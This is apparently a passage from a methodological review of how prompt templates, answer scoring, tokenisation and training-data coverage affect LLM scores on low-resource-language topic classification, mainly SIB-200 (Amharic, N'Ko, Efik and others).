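They conclude that larger generative models do much worse than small multilingual ones on low-resource languages, often worse than guessing. Llama's score in Amharic is too low to support a conclusion about its knowledge of the language. It got five of 204 answers right (2.45%), while always giving the rarest label would have scored 8.3%. If its valid answers had nothing to do with the sentences, only about 10% to 30% of its answers were valid, by the same reasoning as for GPT-4 in N'Ko. If it understood some of the sentences, the share was probably even lower.

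The prompt listed the categories and ended with "Only return the category name", so it was not obviously at fault. Philippy and colleagues do not describe how they turned Llama's replies into labels, and they had not yet released their code. Llama may have replied in Amharic, replied that it could not read the text, or written something unrelated. Phi-3.5-mini, an even smaller chat model, shows the same pattern, scoring 83.3% in English and 3.9% in Amharic.

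XLM-R could not give an invalid answer. For each label, the scoring rule found the k words in the model's vocabulary closest to the English label name and added up their scores, with more weight for closer words:

score(label) = the sum of weight(word) × model score(word) over the k words

XLM-R's 59.8% is far above the 25% it would get by always choosing the largest category. The Amharic sentences must therefore be good enough to classify, and a small model trained partly on Amharic could classify many of them. This does not show that Llama could, because the two models were trained on different texts. Running Llama with label probabilities would help to distinguish between the explanations. A score of 50% would mean that the 2.45% was mostly an artefact, while a score near 20% would give no sign that Llama understood the sentences.

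The XLM-R scores are not strictly zero-shot. Philippy and colleagues chose k by its average accuracy on the development sentences of all supported languages, and Wang and colleagues reject this kind of tuning for tests without labelled data. This probably raised the scores only slightly, since k is a single whole number shared by all the languages, and it is unlikely to explain much of the 57-point gap in Amharic. Philippy and colleagues also propose RoSPrompt, which trains the prompt on eight labelled English examples from each of 14 categories in another dataset. RoSPrompt reached 65.6% in Amharic with XLM-R, but the untrained prompt is the fairer comparison with Llama.

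### When better scoring makes the prompt matter less

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent effect of prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six English benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared the probabilities that the four open models gave to the answer options. They then scored the models' written answers with another language model, which saw the question and judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

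On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with label probabilities to 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The instability may come partly from the templates, some of which require a full phrase such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I", so the probability that it starts with a bare "A" or "B" is a poor indicator of its choice. A judge avoids this problem because it reads the whole reply.

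Careful rules can work as well as the judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Human annotators agreed closely with the judge on most of the benchmarks.

The wording of a prompt can change individual answers even when the average score is stable. According to the annotators, Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on 86% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. A model classifying text in a language it handles poorly may behave more as it does on GPQA Diamond, with many uncertain answers that a small difference in wording can change.

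The judge's reliability may not carry over to low-resource languages. Hua and colleagues tested only English, but a judge in a multilingual test may have to read a reply in Amharic or Nuer. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges sometimes produced output that a program could not read, and that how often this happened depended on the language and the prompt. One large Qwen3 model almost always produced readable output in most settings, but often failed to do so in Greek when it had to reason step by step.

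Topic labels also overlap more than the options in a science test. A judge shown the correct label "health" may too readily accept the reply "medical science", which could equally mean science/technology. A safer method would be to give the judge only the reply and the seven labels and ask which label the reply expresses, with "none" as an option. The program can then compare the judge's answer with the correct label. Native speakers could check a sample in each language.

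### Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) defends counting unreadable answers as wrong, arguing that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language being tested. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of existing tests, and reports results for 15 open models in English and Korean. The instructions told the models to put the final answer inside a typesetting command for a box. The scoring program failed to find an answer in 97.99% of Gemma 3 4B's Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones.

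They then improved the program so that it also recognised Korean phrases meaning "the correct answer is B". One of their tables shows Gemma's failure rate in Korean falling to 1.14%, but another still lists 43.40% of Gemma's Korean replies as having no readable answer. The two figures cannot both be right. Even if the higher one is correct, more than half of the replies contained an answer that the original program had missed. The original failure rate of 97.99% therefore reflects Gemma's use of the box command much more than its ability to answer questions in Korean.

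The researchers read 160 of the responses that still failed after better extraction, ten per model, and found a valid answer in only two. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or gave no answer. Rescoring barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.99, but an individual model could still have moved. Among 15 models, one can move up two places and the correlation will still be about 0.99.

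Invalid answers can greatly change comparisons between languages. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on science and mathematics questions with images in six Indian languages. For Aya-Vision-8B, the program that extracted answers found none in 54.3% of replies in the Dravidian languages and 21.9% in the Indo-Aryan ones. The model's accuracy dropped 13.2 points more in the Dravidian languages, but about two-thirds of that gap depended on how the researchers scored the missing answers. When they counted only valid answers, the gap was at most 4.5 points for any model, but seven of the eight still had a larger drop in the Dravidian languages. The difference was therefore probably real, although the missing answers exaggerated it.

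Counting invalid answers as wrong makes the most sense when someone, such as a newsroom, plans to use the whole system. Leaving them out of the score can also reward a model for avoiding difficult sentences. But someone who wants to know whether a model understands Korean has little reason to care about a typesetting command, especially if the model states the right answer in plain Korean.

BenchHub's argument is also weaker for SIB-200, because the instruction there is usually in English for every language. A model that follows it with English sentences but not with Amharic ones can understand the instruction, so something about the Amharic text changes its behaviour. The replies may indicate what. "Espò" after the Creole sentence about football is evidence that the model understood the sentence, while "I cannot read this language" suggests that it did not. Both are invalid under an English-only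 rule, so neither counting all invalid answers as wrong nor dropping them all gives a good measure of comprehension.

The best approach is to read a sample of the invalid answers in each language. If a bilingual reader would accept a reply as the right label, its zero is an artefact of the scoring. A reply that contains no answer should still count as wrong when measuring usefulness, but as a failure of comprehension only if there is some sign that the model could not understand the text.

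### What to report

Accuracy on all sentences is the product of two figures that researchers can report separately:

accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

Two invented models, each with 51 correct answers out of 204, show why this matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 204 | 60 |
| Predicted labels | always "science/technology" | all seven labels |
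| Accuracy among valid answers | 25% | 85% |
| Accuracy on all sentences | 25% | 25% |

Model A's answers show no sign of depending on the sentences. Model B usually gives no label, but it classifies well when it does. Researchers can detect model A's problem by printing the number of predictions for each label beside the number of sentences that truly carry it. This comparison could also reveal a program that records the first label whenever a model lists them all.

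Accuracy among valid answers can overstate a model's ability, because the model may give labels mainly for easy sentences. Reporting a range shows how much the score depends on how invalid answers are counted. Model B scores 25% if all its invalid answers are counted as wrong, 96% if they are all counted as right, and 35% if they are credited at a chance rate of one in seven. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* reports its results under several such assumptions, so readers can see which differences hold under all of them. To compare two languages, a researcher can also use only the sentences that received valid answers in both.

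All these figures have to be reported separately for each language. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the share of valid answers for each model, task and prompting method. Overall, 98.49% of answers from the models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, were valid. This is a good result, but the figures combine English and Chinese. In a test of 205 languages, the same overall rate could hide three languages with no valid answers. Publishing the raw replies would let other researchers find such cases and rescore them with a better rule.

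## How tokenisation affects scores in different languages and scripts

The tokeniser splits text in some languages into much smaller pieces than in others. If this leaves the model with input it can hardly use, its score can be low even when every reply is scored correctly. A low score is therefore evidence of a missing capability only if the splitting does no harm.

### From words to fragments

Many current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. Developers build the vocabulary from a large collection of text:

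1. They start with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a character of the Ethiopic script takes three.
2. A program counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens and joins the most frequent pair into a new token. In English, "t" and "h" might become "th".
3. The program repeats this, so that "th" and "e" might become "the", until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. GPT-5's has about 200,000 tokens.
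4. The finished tokeniser applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

Common words therefore become single tokens, and rare words stay split into several pieces. Text in a script that hardly appeared in the collection may stay split into single bytes.

The sentence "The team scored two goals in the last ten minutes and won the match" has 14 words, all common, so a tokeniser built mostly on English probably turns it into 14 tokens. An Amharic version, "ቡድኑ በመጨረሻዎቹ አስር ደቂቃዎች ውስጥ ሁለት ጎሎችን አስቆጥሮ ጨዋታውን አሸነፈ", has 10 words and 42 Ethiopic characters. A tokeniser with no merges for this script would turn those words into 126 single-byte tokens, three for each character.

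The usual measure of this is fertility:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is 14 / 14 = 1.0 for the English sentence and 126 / 10 = 12.6 for the Amharic one. GPT-5's tokeniser does somewhat better than the worst case. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured its fertility on FLORES sentences and found 1.22 in English, 2.26 in Yoruba, 8.97 in Amharic and 10.86 in N'Ko, a West African language with its own alphabet. At the Amharic rate, the football sentence would be about 90 tokens, or two per character, so a typical token would be only part of a character.

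Fertility depends on the tokeniser as well as the language. Ovcharov compared how six tokenisers split the Ukrainian word *vidpovidalnist* ("responsibility"). Gemma 2 splits it into four pieces that roughly match its meaningful parts, while Qwen3 splits it into nine, several of them single letters. Llama 3.3 also needs only four tokens, although its vocabulary is smaller than Qwen3's. The share of the vocabulary that developers devote to Cyrillic seems to matter more than the vocabulary's total size.

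Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, count the tokens in parallel texts instead of using fertility, because linguists have no agreed definition of a word and the amount of meaning in a word varies between languages. In the football sentence, fertility is about nine times as high in Amharic as in English, but the Amharic version has fewer words, so it has only about six times as many tokens (90 against 14).

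### Which effects can matter for a single sentence

Long inputs cost more and take up more of a model's context window, but length should hardly affect a prompted model's accuracy on SIB-200, whose sentences typically have 15 to 30 words. Even at N'Ko's rate, 30 words come to about 330 tokens, and current models can read many thousands. Length matters more for the small classifiers that researchers fine-tune for comparison. Adelani and colleagues limited XLM-R to 164 tokens per input, which a heavily fragmented sentence could exceed.

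Unknown characters lower scores more than inefficient tokenisation does. XLM-R's tokeniser does not fall back on bytes, so it replaces every character outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. If this happens to most of a sentence, the model cannot identify the topic, however well it has learned the language. Byte-level tokenisers avoid this problem because they can encode any text, even if inefficiently.

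If tokenisation lowers a prompted model's score, the most likely reason is therefore that the model has weak representations of word fragments. A model that receives "goals" as one token has seen that token in thousands of training sentences about sport. If it receives the Amharic word as eight fragments, each of which also occurs in many unrelated words, it first has to identify the word they form. It can learn to do this with enough training text, but the languages whose words the tokeniser splits into the most fragments often have little text available.

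### Fertility and accuracy across languages

The broadest study of whether fragmented languages score lower is by Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*. They used AfriMMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge questions from IrokoBench, in 16 African languages and five subjects. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × fertility

The slope b, the change in accuracy for each additional token per word, was negative in all 50 cases. It was significant at the 5% level in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for the false discovery rate. The steepest slope was −0.185, or 18.5 percentage points lower accuracy per additional token, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics. For DeepSeek R1 on general facts, the slope was close to zero.

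All 50 slopes are negative, but they are far from independent, because every regression uses much the same languages and a language that one tokeniser fragments is likely to be fragmented by the others too. If Swahili has lower fertility than Ewe and also far more training text, the difference in training text can make all 50 slopes more negative. Lundin and colleagues say that fertility is confounded with the availability of training data and that they did not separate the two. Their published statistics also imply 17 languages per regression instead of 16. If the extra one is English, its low fertility and high scores make every slope steeper.

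Comparing models within one language is also confounded, because the models differ in much more than their tokenisers. Ovcharov gave seven models 347 questions on Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Models with lower fertility tended to do better (rank correlation −0.43), but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

It is more useful to compare models that share a tokeniser, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do. Somide gives their tokeniser's fertility relative to English for several languages in SIB-200. The accuracy figures below come from Adelani and colleagues.

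| Language | Fertility relative to English | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Hausa | 1.7 | 38.2% | 45.1% |
| Yoruba | 2.6 | 33.8% | 40.5% |
| N'Ko | 8.8 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Amharic | 9.7 | 23.4% | 58.8% |

The tokeniser splits Amharic words into far more tokens than Hausa or Yoruba words, yet GPT-4 scored higher in Amharic than in either. Amharic and N'Ko have similar fertility (the average number of tokens per word), but GPT-4's scores in the two languages are 55 points apart. Fertility therefore does not explain how these languages rank by score.

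GPT-4 scored 35 points higher than GPT-3.5 in Amharic, although both models split the text into the same tokens. In Sinhala, which also has its own script, the score rose from 22.5% to 70.3%. Some of these gains may come from fewer invalid answers. Fragmentation may also have held GPT-3.5 back more than GPT-4, but it does not set a fixed limit on scores.

DeepSeek V3 and R1 also share a tokeniser, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. On AfriMMLU, R1 averaged 67.1% across the African languages and V3 averaged 54.0%, while their English scores were less than two points apart. With the same tokeniser, R1's gap between English and the African languages was a third smaller than V3's.

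### Why fertility is not just a measure of training data

High fertility has causes other than a shortage of training text, which is the rival explanation for low scores. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages, each on 300 megabytes of text in a single language. When they compared tokenisers with the same vocabulary size, the number of tokens needed for the same FLORES sentences still varied widely between languages.

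One cause of the differences between languages is that most tokenisers split text at spaces before they look for merges. Languages use different numbers of spaces to say the same thing, so this rule restricts merges more in some languages than in others. In experiments, allowing tokens to run across spaces reduced the differences, as did choosing a vocabulary size for each language. Training the tokenisers on translations of the same text had little effect.

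Developers could therefore change how many tokens a language's text is split into without collecting more text in that language. To measure the effect on accuracy, someone would have to train two language models on the same text with different tokenisers and test both. Arnett and colleagues trained only tokenisers, so their results do not show that fewer tokens would raise topic-classification scores. They describe the evidence linking token counts to model performance as uncertain. Several studies found that models do better when their tokenisers need fewer tokens, but a carefully controlled study, limited to English, found no relationship.

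### The same language in two scripts

SIB-200 comes closer to an experiment because it includes eight languages in two scripts each, so the script changes while the language and content stay the same. Adelani and colleagues compared XLM-R with a much simpler classifier trained from scratch on the labelled sentences. Its input was n-grams, sequences of up to three neighbouring units. The paper calls them word n-grams in one place, but a score of 74.7% in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, suggests that the units were characters.

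Each cell below gives the accuracy in the two scripts, in the order named. The first two classifiers were trained on labelled sentences in the same language and script, while GPT-4 was given only a prompt.

| Language and scripts | N-gram classifier | XLM-R, fine-tuned | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minangkabau: Latin, Arabic | 52.7 / 52.7 | 85.4 / 38.1 | 36.7 / 11.2 |
| Banjar: Latin, Arabic | 59.9 / 58.7 | 84.0 / 42.3 | 44.1 / 20.5 |
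| Acehnese: Latin, Arabic | 64.4 / 60.8 | 80.2 / 48.0 | 22.1 / 14.2 |
| Kanuri: Latin, Arabic | 60.2 / 48.2 | 61.8 / 41.8 | 12.0 / 1.8 |
| Tamasheq: Latin, Tifinagh | 52.8 / 52.1 | 55.1 / 26.9 | 17.7 / 3.3 |
| Standard Arabic: Arabic, Latin | 70.9 / 56.1 | 87.8 / 44.8 | 77.6 / 61.5 |
| Kashmiri: Arabic, Devanagari | 65.2 / 61.5 | 77.4 / 74.4 | 46.0 / 21.7 |
| Chinese: simplified, traditional | 74.7 / 75.2 | 90.1 / 91.6 | 79.5 / 78.8 |

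On average, the n-gram classifier's score differed by about 5 points between scripts, GPT-4's by 15 and XLM-R's by 27. The clearest case is Minangkabau, where XLM-R scored 47 points lower on the Arabic-script sentences. The n-gram classifier did equally well in both scripts, so the Arabic-script sentences contain enough information to identify the topic.

When the simple classifier used XLM-R's tokens instead of n-grams, it tended to do better in the same scripts as XLM-R. This classifier had no earlier training, so the difference between scripts must come from how the tokeniser splits the text. The difference was often larger for XLM-R, probably because it had also seen more text in the more common script. Tokenisation and training data therefore both seem to contribute to XLM-R's losses.

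The GPT-4 results are harder to interpret because several of its lower scores are below chance, so invalid answers probably account for part of the difference. Romanised Arabic is more informative. GPT-4 scored 77.6% in Arabic script, so it can clearly process the language, but it scored 16 points lower on the same sentences in Latin letters. The n-gram classifier's score fell almost as much, which suggests that the romanised text is itself harder to classify.

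### Transliteration as a test

Transliteration, or rewriting a text in another script, makes this kind of comparison possible in almost any language. An evaluator could convert the Amharic test sentences into Latin letters with a fixed table that gives each character a unique spelling. The evaluator would then compare the model's answers to the two versions of each sentence, keeping the template, labels and scoring rule the same.

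If converting the Amharic text to Latin letters clearly raised the score, that would show the model had learned more Amharic than its score in the original script reflected. A fall would be much harder to interpret, because the training data may have included very little Amharic in Latin letters. The conversion could then split words into fewer tokens but replace familiar spellings with unfamiliar ones. The conversion table also has to match how people romanise Amharic in practice, or the model is unlikely to recognise the words.

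### Scripts outside the vocabulary

The tokeniser is the most likely cause of XLM-R's failure in N'Ko. Even after fine-tuning on labelled N'Ko sentences, XLM-R scored 23.2%, slightly less than it would get by always choosing the largest category. The n-gram classifier trained on the same sentences scored 70.3%. In Tamazight, which uses the Tifinagh script, XLM-R scored 23.9% and the n-gram classifier scored 61.2%.

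Adelani and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. They had already trained a version of XLM-R further on text in dozens of African languages, which raised its average score but left N'Ko at 22.0%. For another version, they added 20,000 tokens learned from N'Ko and Tifinagh text before the further training. This version scored 40.5% in N'Ko and averaged 45.8% in the two Tifinagh languages, up from 26.2%, so missing characters had caused a large part of the failure. Both scores were still below the n-gram classifier's, probably because there was too little text for the model to learn good representations of the new tokens.

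Another approach does away with the vocabulary altogether. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, trained models that read text as an image. They fine-tuned these models and several others on SIB-200 in 77 languages and reported F1 scores:

| Language | XLM-R | Pixel model, English only | Largest pixel model, 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
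| N'Ko | 18.2 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Dzongkha | 17.0 | 54.1 | 59.9 |
| Yoruba | 36.0 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Amharic | 80.0 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| Average of 77 languages | 65.4 | 52.9 | 64.4 |

Before fine-tuning, none of the pixel models had been trained on N'Ko, and one had been trained only on English. Their scores of around 60 therefore show how much a model can learn from labelled sentences when it can process the script, rather than any earlier knowledge of N'Ko. The English-only pixel model also beat XLM-R in Yoruba, by 20 points. Unknown characters are unlikely to explain this gap, because Yoruba uses Latin letters, most of which are in XLM-R's vocabulary. Kesen and colleagues attribute such results to XLM-R's poor segmentation and representation of languages unlike those in its training data, though the models also differ in other ways.

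XLM-R scored over 30 points higher than the pixel models in Amharic. Its vocabulary covers the Ethiopic script and, unlike the pixel models, it had been trained on Amharic text. Removing the tokeniser eliminates one obstacle, but the model still has to learn the language.

These experiments do not explain GPT-4's score of 3.6% in N'Ko, because GPT-4's tokeniser passes on every character as bytes. GPT-4 would probably have done badly in N'Ko even with a better tokeniser. It scored only 17.2% in Bambara, which is closely related to N'Ko but uses Latin letters, and GPT-5's tokeniser splits Bambara into only 2.4 tokens per word.

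### Whether tokenisation counts as an artefact

Unlike the template and the scoring rule, which an evaluator can change, the tokeniser is part of the model. It would reduce accuracy on a newsroom's Amharic articles as much as on the test sentences, so in this sense the loss is not an artefact of the evaluation.

The loss still does not necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge of the language. Someone who speaks fluent Hindi but cannot read Devanagari would fail a written Hindi test, and their score would reflect their inability to read the script rather than their knowledge of Hindi. If a model classified transliterated Amharic sentences well, it would be able to classify Amharic even if it scored poorly in the original script. The difference also matters to developers because extending the tokeniser's vocabulary can fix a reading problem, but a lack of knowledge requires more training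 text.

An evaluator can still introduce an artefact during tokenisation by giving the model text in a form that its users would not type. Unicode, the standard for storing characters, can represent many accented letters either as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate marks. The two forms look identical on screen, but Somide warns that, in scripts with many such marks, some tokenisers may produce up to twice as many tokens for one form as for the other. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the fertility of the test sentences with that of ordinary text in the same language.

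## What uneven language coverage in training explains

Papers usually attribute a low score to too little training text in the language. A shortage of text limits what the model can do in that language, whereas a bad template or a strict scoring rule only hides an ability it may have. A low score in Nuer therefore probably reflects a lack of ability if the training data contained almost no Nuer. But if the data contained plenty of Amharic, a low score in Amharic is a reason to check the prompt, the scoring and the test sentences first.

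### Four kinds of coverage

XLM-R is useful here because its developers published how much text they trained it on in each language. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, lists 0.1 gigabytes for Assamese and Oromo and 57.5 for Bulgarian. The training data included over 300 gigabytes of English, according to *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022).

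The table lists some of these amounts alongside SIB-200 scores from Adelani and colleagues. The n-gram classifier learned only from labelled sentences in the language, so its score shows how well a classifier can do without any other text.

| Language | Text in XLM-R's training data | N-gram classifier | XLM-R, labels in the same language | XLM-R, English labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 0.1 GB, plus related Bengali | 63.4% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
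| Malagasy | 0.2 GB | 61.1% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| Oromo | 0.1 GB | 53.2% | 62.0% | 45.8% |
| Occitan | none, but related Catalan and French | 60.9% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Dari | none, but nearly identical Persian | 64.7% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | none, but Persian in another script | 67.0% | 59.8% | 37.5% |
| Ewe | none, and no close relative | 71.5% | 56.4% | 32.7% |

A model can do well in a language missing from its training data if it was trained on a close relative, as the Occitan and Dari results show. The relative helps much less if it uses a different script. Dari and Tajik are both varieties of Persian, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic, and XLM-R scored 51 points lower in Tajik than in Dari when it had only English labels. Ewe had no such relative in the training data, and XLM-R did worse in it than the n-gram classifier even after training on Ewe labels.

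Training data can also include only one kind of text in a language. Much of the available text in Efik, a language of southeastern Nigeria, comes from Jehovah's Witness publications. A model could learn a lot of Efik grammar from these and still rarely encounter the words for a football match or an election.

It is not always clear whether a language is missing from a model's training data. One table in the SIB-200 paper lists Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic as absent from XLM-R's training data, and another lists them as present. Corpus builders sort web text with language-identification software, as *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) describes for XLM-R's corpus. If the software has no label for a variety, it may label the text as a related one, so a published list of languages can omit some that are in the training data.

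### How little text can be enough

Adelani and colleagues found that XLM-R scored above 80% in almost all languages with as little as 0.1 GB of training text, and that scores levelled off above about 1 GB. In their per-language table, only four of the roughly 90 covered languages scored below 80%: Scottish Gaelic (79.9%), Somali (78.7%), Xhosa (70.7%) and Oromo (62.0%).

These scores come from a classifier that had also trained on 701 labelled sentences in each language, so they don't show that 0.1 GB is enough for zero-shot prompting. The scores with only English labels better indicate what XLM-R learned from unlabelled text. They are still high for Assamese but much lower for Oromo. The result also depends on model size. The smaller version of XLM-R, with about half as many parameters, scored 75.5% in Assamese and only 34.2% in Oromo after training on the same labels.

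XLM-R's training on Bengali, which is related to Assamese and shares its script, is probably part of the reason it scored higher on Assamese than on Oromo. The amount of text doesn't explain the gap, since XLM-R was trained on more Oromo (8 million tokens) than Assamese (5 million). Bad Oromo test sentences are also an unlikely explanation, because a version of XLM-R with further training on African languages scored 82.6% on them.

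GPT-4 scored 49.2% in Assamese, 37 points below XLM-R with English labels. OpenAI has not disclosed how much Assamese text GPT-4 was trained on, but XLM-R needed very little. This weakens the case that a shortage of text explains GPT-4's score, and the 2023 template and scoring are at least as suspect.

### Five times the languages, lower scores

Glot-500 was trained on text in about 500 languages, including 177 of the 205 in SIB-200, while XLM-R covers only 90 of the 205. Yet Glot-500 gave the best result in just three languages. Adelani and colleagues suggest this is because much of its training text was religious, unlike the news and travel writing in SIB-200.

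The smaller version of XLM-R has 270 million parameters and Glot-500 has 395 million, but XLM-R did better on average (71.0% against 64.2%, weighting language families equally), so size doesn't explain the result. In the Atlantic-Congo family, Glot-500 covers 32 of 34 languages and XLM-R covers two, but the smaller XLM-R scored 50.5% and Glot-500 scored 49.6%. Adding a language to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score.

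Religious text may not be the whole reason. Glot-500 also scored seven points lower than the smaller XLM-R in English, even though both models had varied English text. Spreading the model's capacity over 500 languages may have lowered its performance in all of them. Testing the religious-text explanation would require two otherwise identical models, one trained on scripture and the other on the same amount of news.

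### Stand-ins for undisclosed training data

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish how much of their training text is in each language, so researchers use substitutes. The most common are the resource classes that Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets each had in two catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages it had, which they used as a measure of unlabelled text. Class 0, with almost no resources, has 2,191 languages. The best-resourced class, class 5, has seven, including English, Japanese and French.

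The classes describe the data available around 2020, and a particular model's training data may have been quite different. SIB-200's language list puts Norwegian Bokmål in class 1, alongside Aymara, and Dutch in class 4, but XLM-R's corpus has more Norwegian (49.0 GB) than Dutch (29.3 GB). Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal compared the classes with each language's share of the training data for five models. The correlation was 0.52 for mBERT and 0.48 for XLM-R, but only 0.18 for GPT-3. These correlations may understate how closely the two rankings agree, because a few languages dominate such data.

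A language's share of a public web corpus is a more direct measure of coverage, but it varies with the crawl and the filtering. *InfoXLM* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce XLM-R's corpus by the published method. The result had 7.0 GB of Bulgarian instead of 57.5 GB, and it included Tajik, which XLM-R's corpus did not. Sizes in gigabytes are also hard to compare across languages, because some scripts need more bytes per character. XLM-R's corpus has more gigabytes of Lao than of Malagasy (0.6 against 0.2) but fewer tokens (17 million against 25 million).

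Developers' claims of support are the weakest substitute for data on training coverage. Gemini is said to support over 400 languages, but Google has not named them. Even when a developer names a language, "support" could mean anything from a few megabytes of training text to thorough testing. Some researchers instead estimate coverage from a model's internal representations, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

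### Two studies of about 200 languages

Two studies from 2024 examined which features of a language best predict its SIB-200 score. The models they tested are now old and weak, but the studies remain among the broadest on this question.

Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal tested mBERT, XLM-R, GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Bloom, Bloomz and XGLM, three families of open models with up to 7.5 billion parameters. They used decision trees to find the feature and cut-off that best divide the languages into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. They built three trees for each of the 31 combinations of model and method, one for all languages, one for those seen in training and one for those not seen, for a total of 93.

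| Languages in the analysis | Most important feature | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| All | share of training data | 29 of 31 |
| Seen in training | share of training data | 22 of 31 |
| Not seen in training | script | 23 of 31 |
| Not seen in training | language family | 8 of 31 |

When the decision trees covered all languages, the cut-off for a language's share of the training data was usually between 0% and 0.175%. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal therefore conclude that whether a model has seen a language matters more than how much of it the model has seen. This fits the XLM-R results. For GPT-3.5, however, they had to use GPT-3's language statistics instead.

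The p-values, all below 0.001, make the results look more certain than they are. Each tree searched for the split with the largest difference in scores, and the researchers then tested that difference on the same languages. Such a search finds large differences even in noise. Some of the scores were also close to chance. The smallest Bloom model had an average F1 of 0.174 in 29 of the languages it had seen, so the tree may partly have been predicting which label the model tended to output.

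Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel (2024), in *Beyond Data Quantity*, tested Bloom, Bloomz and XGLM again, with and without solved examples, on topic classification and on translation into English. They trained regression models to predict each score from 12 features, then used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. One feature was token similarity, which measures the overlap between the sets of tokens A and B that a tokeniser produces for two languages:

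similarity(A, B) = tokens in both sets / tokens in either set

Country similarity applies the same formula to the countries where each language is spoken. In topic classification, model size was the most important feature in three of six settings, token similarity in two and the share of training data in one. Country similarity was often among the top four features. Script had little importance of its own, which seems to contradict the first study. But languages in different scripts share few tokens, so some of the importance assigned to token similarity may be due to script.

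The low prediction errors that Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues report do not establish their claim that they left out no important feature. The mean squared errors for classification, between 0.001 and 0.009, correspond to typical errors of about 3 to 9 points. In one setting, the features explained only 64.5% of the variation. Even perfect predictions would not rule out a missing cause. If translations are worse in languages with little text, for example, a language's share of the training data can predict the drop in scores caused by bad translation.

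### Four Nigerian languages

*Ibom NLP* (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four related languages that they barely cover: Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro, all from Akwa Ibom State in Nigeria. Linguists translated the FLORES sentences into each language, and the team copied the SIB-200 labels onto the translations. The models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

| Model | Solved examples | English | Anaang | Efik | Ibibio | Oro |
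|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 89.2% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 87.3% | 56.9% | 45.1% | 41.7% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 0 | 92.7% | 57.8% | 41.7% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 85.3% | 55.9% | 42.2% | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 87.7% | 60.3% | 67.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 84.8% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 87.8% | 70.1% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
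| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 89.2% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 88.7% | 73.5% | 79.4% | 80.9% | 65.2% |

In Efik, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32 points higher than GPT-4.1 without solved examples, although the two were almost equal in English. Both models were given the same sentences, so bad translations can't explain the gap. Better training coverage is a natural explanation, and Kalejaiye and colleagues suggest that Gemini is probably more multilingual. But Google has not said whether Efik is one of its 400 languages, so it would be circular to infer from the score that Gemini was trained on Efik and then use that to explain the score.

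Coverage does not explain all of the differences in scores. Efik has the most text available of the four languages, yet GPT-4.1 scored 17 points higher in Anaang than in Efik. XLM-R, whose training data contained none of the four, also did best in Anaang (65.0%) after training on labelled sentences. The Anaang translations may be easier to classify, for example because they contain more words borrowed from English.

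Twenty solved examples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 14 points in Oro and by one point in English. Twenty sentences can teach a model only a little Oro, so the model's low zero-shot score in Oro probably came partly from uncertainty about the task. GPT-4.1 did not improve with five examples, but this may not mean that it lacked ability in the languages, because the examples may have been unhelpful. Five examples can illustrate at most five of the seven labels, and they lowered o4-mini's English score by seven points.

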